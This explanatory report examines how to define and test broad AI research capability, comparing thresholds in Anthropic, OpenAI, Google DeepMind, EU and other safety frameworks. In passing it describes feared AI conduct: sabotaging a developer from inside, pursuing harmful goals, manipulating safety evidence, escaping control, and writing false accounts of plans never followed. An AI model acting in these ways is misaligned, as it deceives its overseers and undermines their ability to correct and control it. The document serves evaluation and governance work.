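# Broad research and development capability in general-purpose AI: how to define it and test for it

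## What broad research capability is and why it is assessed

Broad research and development capability is an AI system's ability to do research and develop technology at expert level across many fields, including work that combines fields. A system with this ability could propose a new battery material, plan the experiments to test it and work out how a factory should make it, and could also do equally good work in robotics or immunology. Some AI developers and policy researchers treat the ability as a danger sign because they think it could shift military and economic power faster than governments can adjust. Most of them also expect it to do a great deal of good. Assessors try to establish whether a system has the ability, or is close to having it, while there is still time to put safeguards in place.

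### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a chatbot that can translate a contract and find the bug in a program fits this definition.

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output. An agent is a model with tools that let it take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If a chemist wants to know why an experiment failed, a model alone can list likely causes, while an agent can open the data files, rerun the analysis, correct the code and try again. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and act in many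 steps. This change matters a great deal for research because very little research consists of answering one question.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could spread and sustain copies of itself (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*). The paper distinguishes such tests from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it pursued harmful ends itself.

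A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. Karnofsky (2024) calls this a "tripwire" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. In Karnofsky's example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through instructions, tools, budget and further training. GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its results. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look safe, and even careful organisations make this mistake. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, although it thought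 it was unlikely to have substantially underrated its models.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. To measure uplift in making weapons, Karnofsky suggests giving amateurs a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and comparing those who have the model with a control group that has the same equipment and public sources but no model. In research, a system that makes each scientist ten times as productive may change a field as much as one that replaces them, so an assessor who looks only for full replacement could miss the effect of uplift.

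### The concern

The argument for assessing broad research capability begins with the fact that software can be copied. A human expert takes decades to train and can work on only so much at once. When an AI system can do that expert's job, whoever runs it can start a thousand more copies, as long as they can pay for the computing power. Karnofsky, who wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asks what risks would follow if a model had the cognitive abilities of some type of human expert and its owners could copy it, run it at scale and offer it to many users. He says the top AI research teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each in 2024, and a model that could stand in for them might be the equivalent of adding hundreds of thousands.

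If something similar happened in weapons design, surveillance, robotics and energy, new technology in those fields would arrive sooner, and several technologies might arrive together. Societies usually cope with a harmful new technology by reacting to its first small incidents, which takes time. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. If AI made fraud easier, early cases might push banks to invest in better detection, partly with the same kind of AI, before the losses grew very large. Treaties, export controls and safety rules tend to take longer to change than a bank's software. If ten years of weapons research took two, new weapons could exist before there were rules to control them.

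Speed matters more when some actors get the results before others. A company or country that was a few months ahead during very fast progress could end up with vastly more capable systems than its rivals, and the competition would favour whoever took the fewest precautions. A state that was far behind could also become competitive by stealing a leading model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy). Karnofsky makes these points about AI research, where a lead may keep growing because better AI helps to build better AI. They apply only partly to other fields.

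But a research result still has to be turned into a weapon or a power station. Karnofsky himself assumes AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee would, so a hundred thousand copies of an AI materials chemist might all have to wait for the same furnace. How much AI would speed up a field depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is building, testing and waiting, so the speedup is likely to differ between cryptography and nuclear fusion. Karnofsky also calls the risks from global power imbalances, and from AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, speculative and highly debatable. He has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

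This literature sets a high threshold for severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. They also set aside structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them. Much of the worry about broad research capability concerns structural risks. A test may show that a system can do the work of an expert team in robotics, but whether this would upset the balance of power depends on factories, rivals and governments, which the test does not measure.

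### The benefits

Medicine and clean energy could benefit in the same way. Copies of an expert team could work on rare diseases that attract few researchers, search for new kinds of antibiotics to treat resistant infections, or screen many more candidate materials for batteries and solar cells than human laboratories have the staff to test. Anthropic expects frontier models to accelerate scientific discovery and transform healthcare, though a company's hopes for its own product are weak evidence of how large the benefit will be. Still, if copied expertise would speed up weapons research, it would probably speed up drug research too. Physical work would limit both, since clinical trials take years and so does building a prototype missile.

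Research in a single field can also have both good and bad results. Cheap clean power would help nearly everyone, but it would also give a strategic advantage to the first country to have it. Research into vaccines and detection would make biological attacks less damaging. Karnofsky says that AI with strong cyber skills might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but that this is not guaranteed, especially in the short run. The same caution seems right for research in general.

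Delaying useful work does harm, so safeguards that cause delay need to be justified. Karnofsky argues that, in principle, a safeguard is worth having when the reduction in expected damage outweighs its drawbacks, including the beneficial uses it postpones or restricts. He calls this a high bar. The comparison is also hard to make, because the evidence on risk comes late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

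According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 2026 essay that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because of its great benefits. But in the same essay, he announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

### From dangerous skills to general research ability

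The practice of listing dangerous capabilities took shape in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes published a table of nine. It listed cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. Most of these are ways of exerting influence or threatening security. The table left out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, even though they may be relevant to the same harms.

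That table covers research ability only in pieces. The weapons entry includes scientific discoveries that make novel weapons possible. The AI development entry covers a model that builds new AI systems or makes the people who build them much more productive. The long-horizon planning entry covers plans that run across many fields and adapt to unexpected obstacles. A system with all three capabilities would have a good part of what an expert research team needs, yet no entry covers the general ability. The omission is understandable, because in 2023 this ability would have looked like one more generally useful skill, and one that was still far off. The group did warn that the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities, and asked for research into which combinations were worst.

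By the end of 2024 three leading developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published fairly detailed safety frameworks with thresholds for particular capabilities. Karnofsky reviewed the field that December and wrote that AI able to do research and development on its own in a wide variety of fields might create many disparate risks, and that separate thresholds for fields such as robotics and surveillance might eventually make sense. The only research field in his own list of six thresholds was AI, which he included partly as an early indicator for the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a broader threshold for automated research in fields that include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, though for now the company tests only AI research.

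### Why it is harder to assess than a specific skill

For a chemical weapon, an assessor can describe the act to prevent and then build a harmless stand-in for it. Broad research capability has no corresponding act to test for. Designing a lighter electric motor, for example, is ordinary engineering whether the motor ends up in a wheelchair or an attack drone. An assessor who watches a system do it well learns that the system is competent, but showing that it is dangerous requires a separate argument about who would use it and for what. Safeguards are difficult for the same reason. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and lose very few customers, but a model that refused to do research would be of little use to a laboratory.

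Commercial demand also complicates testing, because the research ability that makes a model dangerous is almost the same ability that makes it valuable. Karnofsky expects developers to pursue automated AI research deliberately, since it would speed up their own work, so a rising score is both good for business and a warning. Publishing results is awkward too. Shevlane and colleagues point out that scores on dangerous capabilities often track a model's overall ability, so a developer who shares them may alert competitors and push them to cut corners on safety.

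Fields of research also differ in how long their results take to check. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in seconds, whereas a claim about a drug may need years of trials, and a system that excels at the first kind of work may be poor at the second. Karnofsky concedes that even within AI research, many of the tasks that matter would take months and a large computing budget to complete. Assessors therefore rely on short tasks with clear answers, although much of research is messier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this limit in November 2026 when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR cautioned that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade,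 and might not extend to "messy" work.

Much of this depends on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November the company had told the US securities regulator that it had met its current AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. AI research is the field that AI developers know best, and they have no comparable staff or records for judging progress in energy or robotics.

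### Who assesses

Developers do most of the testing. They know how they built the model and can examine it more deeply than an outsider who has only a public interface. Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for developers' evaluations. But because developers have a commercial interest in the results, Shevlane and colleagues also wanted independent researchers to have access to the model and outside auditors to judge whether it is safe to train or release. They described the supply of such auditors in 2023 as under-developed.

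METR's work at Anthropic shows how extensive an outside check can now be. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR staff reviewed internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic then redacted much of the result. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that details of what is speeding up AI development could give rivals a roadmap.

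Governments take part through specialist institutes and regulators. The institutes, such as those that Britain and the United States founded as AI safety institutes, develop and run tests but generally cannot forbid a release. Regulators could forbid one where the law gave them the power. Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. In November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license. According to NDTV, the Trump administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves.

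Assessment has to start early because a model that does research can begin changing a field from inside the company that built it. A model that gives advice on weapons, by contrast, endangers the public mainly once it is released or stolen. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might need to evaluate highly capable models before using them internally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into later ones. Most research projects take much longer than that, so any test completed in that time has to rely on shorter work.

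## How existing safety frameworks set the threshold

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which abilities it will watch for, the level at which it will act, and what it will then do. The main developers' frameworks all have a threshold for AI research, and Anthropic's also names research in other fields. These thresholds use different measures and baselines, so the same system could cross one company's threshold and stay well below another's.

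The texts also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between February and July 2026. The Anthropic wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and European Union wording comes from texts published in 2025, and any later version would replace it.

### Anthropic's threshold for research in key domains

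Anthropic's threshold comes closest to broad research capability. A system meets it if it could do all the work of large, leading research teams, or at least speed that work up dramatically, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, so other fields, such as semiconductor manufacturing, could presumably qualify too.

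Anthropic's description does not require ability in several fields at once, as broad research capability does. A system that could automate only robotics research would therefore fit it. The description also does not mention work that combines fields, such as designing a new battery and the robot that will assemble it.

In practice, the threshold is much narrower than its opening description. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess than other fields and capable of causing the other dangers by itself. It treats the threshold as met if either of two conditions about AI research holds. A model that could replace every battery researcher in the world would fit the opening description but meet neither condition.

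The substitution condition requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Presumably, then, an AI workforce could cost up to five times as much as the people and still count. The test is demanding because models that did 95 per cent of the work and left the hardest 5 per cent to people would fail it, even though the company might be moving far faster than before.

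The acceleration condition covers that case. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. This rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

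This condition describes how fast a company is progressing, so no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. According to Zinner, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in which it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told the securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and on future models. But the filing did not identify those models or give the size of the expected acceleration, so an outsider cannot check the forecast.

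Outside evaluators have found it hard to tell, even in retrospect, whether models have crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

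The acceleration condition would also be harder to apply to energy or robotics. Anthropic can at least observe its own staff and models, whereas progress in energy comes from thousands of firms and universities that keep no common records, and much of it depends on construction and regulation. The substitution condition would be easier to apply in these fields, since an assessor could ask whether a system can replace the research staff of a particular robotics company.

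### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no separate threshold for AI research. Its autonomy threshold was based on whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. The checkpoint used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

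The same revision added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic worried that such systems might make AI progress too fast for it to evaluate the risks. It also thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Since the threshold was introduced, AI research has therefore served as a proxy field, one that assessors test in place of others.

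In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level required a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. Two months later Anthropic said that its main worry at the lower level was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, and that this danger generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model.

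Anthropic said in February 2026 that if a model crossed the lower level, the company would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy later that month. The new system has no counterpart to the entry-level threshold, so a model no longer triggers anything just because it could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Losing the entry-level threshold is significant for broad research capability, because an assessor would want some warning before a system could match a large expert team.

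Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the required acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the rate of progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April.

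Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from a fixed historical period to the progress Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes" in how the company applies the threshold.

Version 3.4 made the condition harder to meet by adding the comparison with the fastest past progress. Suppose human work alone once raised AI capabilities by 10 points a year on some scale. The easy improvements then run out, and people alone would manage only 5 points a year, but AI systems bring the total back to 10. This would count as a doubled rate under version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5, but under version 3.4 the company would need 20 points a year, twice its earlier record.

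Anthropic made this change so that the threshold would catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. The company argues that if progress is steady or slowing, there may be good reason to expect that trend to continue. The threshold in version 3.4 therefore depends on whether further acceleration "seems likely", rather than only on whether it could happen, as in version 3.1.

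This reasoning suits self-improvement better than research in general. In the example above, AI systems account for half of the year's progress, which takes a great deal of research ability whether or not the field is speeding up. A state that stole such a system could use it to catch up. An assessor who borrows Anthropic's wording for energy or weapons research would therefore need to decide whether the danger comes from the field's speed or the system's ability.

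### What Anthropic does when the threshold is met

The consequences of reaching a threshold have become more conditional over time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

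Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It will test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings. It will report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert who has no stake in the result.

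Anthropic also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) than all the outsiders who search for them in its reward programmes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October. But the goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison with outsiders used the biological safeguards.

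The industry recommendations are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would need security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could not misuse the system, and that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems might by then have produced much of the evidence, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

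Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. It makes firmer promises for models that it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the AI research threshold, but the promises depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
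- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard and delay its own work until it does.
- If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises do not require a delay when several developers are close together and some are careless, which is the situation many people worry about most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it did so in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company's 14-day waiting period for new models is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. Version 3.4 does not require a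 waiting period when this threshold is reached, although UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering a revision to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

Anthropic's policy attaches the "highly capable" label to individual models, but the company can meet the acceleration condition based on models that do not exist yet. The November determination therefore leaves it unclear which model, if any, now carries the label. This matters because the label triggers a compulsory outside review whenever the public version of a risk report omits information readers need to judge the report. Reviewers receive the private version within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

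In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed Anthropic's new reports because they make the company more open, but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. They preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

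### A second Anthropic threshold that reaches scientific research

Anthropic does have a more precise threshold for one kind of research outside AI, namely research on novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Until May 2026, this threshold was loosely worded and depended on whether an AI system could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

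Under the current wording, the threshold depends on whether a model can stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with the same team using only the best AI models of 2023.

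When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic extends its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, to more uses. These protections include measures against theft of the model and programs that block dangerous requests. The company will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and propose ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early.

This threshold is a useful model for other fields because it specifies the team, the missing expert and the year of comparison. An assessor could similarly ask whether a competent engineering team with an AI system could build a fusion component that would otherwise need one of a few hundred specialists. But the threshold covers only research directed at a weapon, so a system that used the same scientific ability to design vaccines would not cross it, even though that ability might transfer to weapons research.

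### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite, so an assessor should look for a newer version before relying on these levels.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This threshold measures uplift and is close to the reading Anthropic rejected in version 3.1. A system could reach it by making every researcher much more productive, even if overall AI progress stayed well below twice its former rate.

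A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate the improvement of AI systems. Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example) and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI looks for a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic for a doubling, although the two companies measure progress differently.

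The High level calls for stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. As written, this consequence is much firmer than Anthropic's, but it applies at a much higher capability level. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

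The self-improvement category covers only AI. The biological and chemical category covers scientific research only where it leads to a weapon. One way a model can reach that category's Critical level, for example, is by helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. A model that matched the best teams in materials science and robotics might therefore reach neither level in any category.

OpenAI's rules for choosing what to track may explain the omission. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift of economic power towards whoever has the best automated laboratories could be very serious and still not qualify because assessors couldn't measure it.

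### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Two of these levels concern machine-learning research, which in practice is much the same as AI research.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Anthropic, by contrast, can decide that its threshold has been met based on a forecast, so it could act before progress speeds up. It is easier to show that a model has reached Google DeepMind's level, but the evidence may come too late to be of much use.

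A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Anthropic accepts costs up to five times as high but requires that a model can replace the company's whole research staff, so neither condition is plainly stricter. Google DeepMind's reference to "any team" helps assessors because they can compare a system with a particular team and its past projects.

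Google DeepMind recommends protecting models against theft at about RAND's third security level once they reach the acceleration threshold, and its fourth once they reach the automation threshold. It also reviews the safety case (a structured argument that a use is safe enough) before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold. For advanced machine-learning research, it extends this review to large-scale use inside the company, where an automated researcher would probably be used first.

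Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has separate levels for weapons and cyberattacks but none for robotics, energy or materials. The company also does a good deal of scientific research with AI, so it would have more of the staff and records needed to test other fields than a developer that works only on language models.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The entry on loss of control mentions AI that creates or improves other AI systems by itself.

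An appendix lists model capabilities that could contribute to systemic risk, meaning the risk of widespread harm to society. The list includes automating AI research. It also includes long-horizon planning, learning new tasks, using tools and controlling physical systems, all of which an AI system would need for laboratory research. Like the 2023 table of dangerous capabilities by Shevlane and colleagues, the list includes most of the component capabilities but has no entry for research across fields.

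The code also requires signatories to look beyond the four compulsory risks for others that their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer could decide that broad research capability creates such a risk and assess it. But another developer could reach the opposite conclusion about a similar model, because the code doesn't describe this capability.

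Signatories also define their own tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable, so the code has no common baseline or numerical threshold for automated research. It is stricter about how developers act on these decisions. They should go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and should otherwise take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it.

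### Other government texts

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish frameworks that include the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. The law's definition covers only risks from a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Automated research could lead to such an incident, but the definition would not cover a shift in the military balance over five years, because that is not a single incident. Anthropic's own policy defines catastrophic risk more broadly, to include fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and the company handles the law's definition in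 separate compliance documents.

Britain has influenced these thresholds mainly through voluntary agreements. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They did not agree on a list of capabilities, so a company could satisfy this commitment with a threshold for robotics research or with no research threshold at all.

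China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), issued by official standards and cybersecurity bodies, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. By including missiles, it covers some engineering that Western frameworks tend to leave out, but again only for weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a separate framework that year. It covers uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, but not their research in other civilian fields.

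### The thresholds compared

The table compares the frameworks' wording. A framework with separate thresholds for help with research and for full automation has a row for each.

| Framework and threshold | Fields covered | What the assessor measures | Baseline | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, substitution | Energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples; tests cover AI only | Ability to replace the company's research staff | Its research scientists and engineers | All of them, at a cost within a factor of five | Security, logging and alignment plans; outside review; delay in some competitive situations |
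| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Same | Rate of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause | Expected rate without AI's help, and fastest past rate without it | Double both | Same |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Ability to replace a scarce specialist | A well-resourced team with the AI of 2023 | One of perhaps a few hundred specialists | Wider use of existing protections; advice to policymakers |
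| OpenAI 2025, High | AI | Help to each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | One strong mid-career assistant each | Stronger security |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | AI | Superhuman research agent, or time per model generation | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time, for several months | Halt development until safeguards are adequate |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | AI | Faster AI progress after use of the model | Historical rate | A substantial increase | RAND level 3 security; safety review |
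| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | AI | Ability to replace a research team | Any Google team that improves AI | The whole team, at comparable cost | RAND level 4 security; safety review |
| EU Code 2025 | AI research by name; other fields if the developer identifies a systemic risk | Developer decides | Developer decides | None in common | Proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| California SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, loss of control | Risk of a catastrophic incident | None for research ability | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Publish a framework with thresholds |

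## Writing a definition that can be tested

Several of these frameworks define research ability by the people a system could replace, such as Anthropic's research staff or any Google team that improves AI. This works inside an AI company, but it is less useful to an assessor deciding whether a system has just done research in chemistry. That assessor needs a description of the work itself, precise enough that two people watching the same system will usually agree.

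### What counts as research and development

Government statisticians have had a similar problem for more than half a century, because they have to decide which spending to count as research. Their standard reference, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it.

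To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. By these criteria, a routine autopsy to find the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of a death to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D.

The definition covers three kinds of activity, which the OECD illustrates with polymers. Studying how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves under various conditions is basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in view. Adjusting one of those reactions to make a polymer with chosen properties is applied research, because it has a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve a product or process, in this case by scaling the reaction up from the laboratory and working out how to produce the polymer. An assessor should test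 for all three, since a system could explain the theory of a reaction well and still be unable to work out why a large reactor keeps overheating.

The five criteria establish only that an activity is R&D. A poorly executed doctoral project can meet all of them, so an assessor needs a separate standard of quality.

### Applying the five criteria to an AI system

Novelty depends on what people already know. For a business, the OECD compares a finding with the existing knowledge in its industry. With an AI system, the assessor must also ask whether the answer was in the training data or on a web page the system looked up. Developers often don't answer this question. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems, most of them built for computing research, and found a documented method for checking novelty in only 38 per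 cent.

The OECD also excludes copying and reverse engineering, because they add no new knowledge. This makes sense for statistics but much less for security, because a state that used AI to copy a rival's jet engine might gain a great deal of military power. An assessor concerned about such gains should also test the AI's ability to copy existing technology and report those results separately.

Creativity is the hardest criterion to apply to AI. According to the OECD, human input is inherent to creativity in R&D, and every project needs a researcher's contribution. Read literally, this means an AI system working alone could never do R&D, however good its results. *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), the OECD's draft supplement to the manual, acknowledges that AI is helping to redefine the role of researchers but keeps all five criteria.

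The simplest solution is to drop the criterion's human requirement but still require ideas that are not obvious. The OECD summarises a workable test for software from Britain's tax authority. Combining standard technologies can count as R&D if a competent professional could not readily deduce how to make them work together. Chemists or robotics engineers could apply the same test to an AI system's proposal. They should write down how they would tackle the problem before seeing the system's answer, because good ideas tend to look obvious afterwards.

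A project has an uncertain outcome if nobody can tell at the start whether it will succeed, or how much time and money it will need. The OECD requires the uncertainty to be scientific or technical, so doubts about whether customers will buy the product do not count. With AI, the assessor also has to decide whose uncertainty matters. If a system can simulate a million molecules overnight, a search that would have taken chemists years may become routine. What experts without the system would have been unsure about is a better reference point than the system's own uncertainty, which could rule out work just because the system does it well. Exam questions do not meet this criterion because the people who set them already know the answers, but they can still test knowledge that research requires.

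Work is systematic if someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records of the process and outcome. Software can log every step an agent takes, so this should be easy to check. But a language model can write a tidy account of a plan it never followed, so the assessor should rely on the log rather than the agent's report. Outsiders often cannot see such logs. Ding and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the 24 systems had public code, but only 38 per cent had the step-by-step records or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

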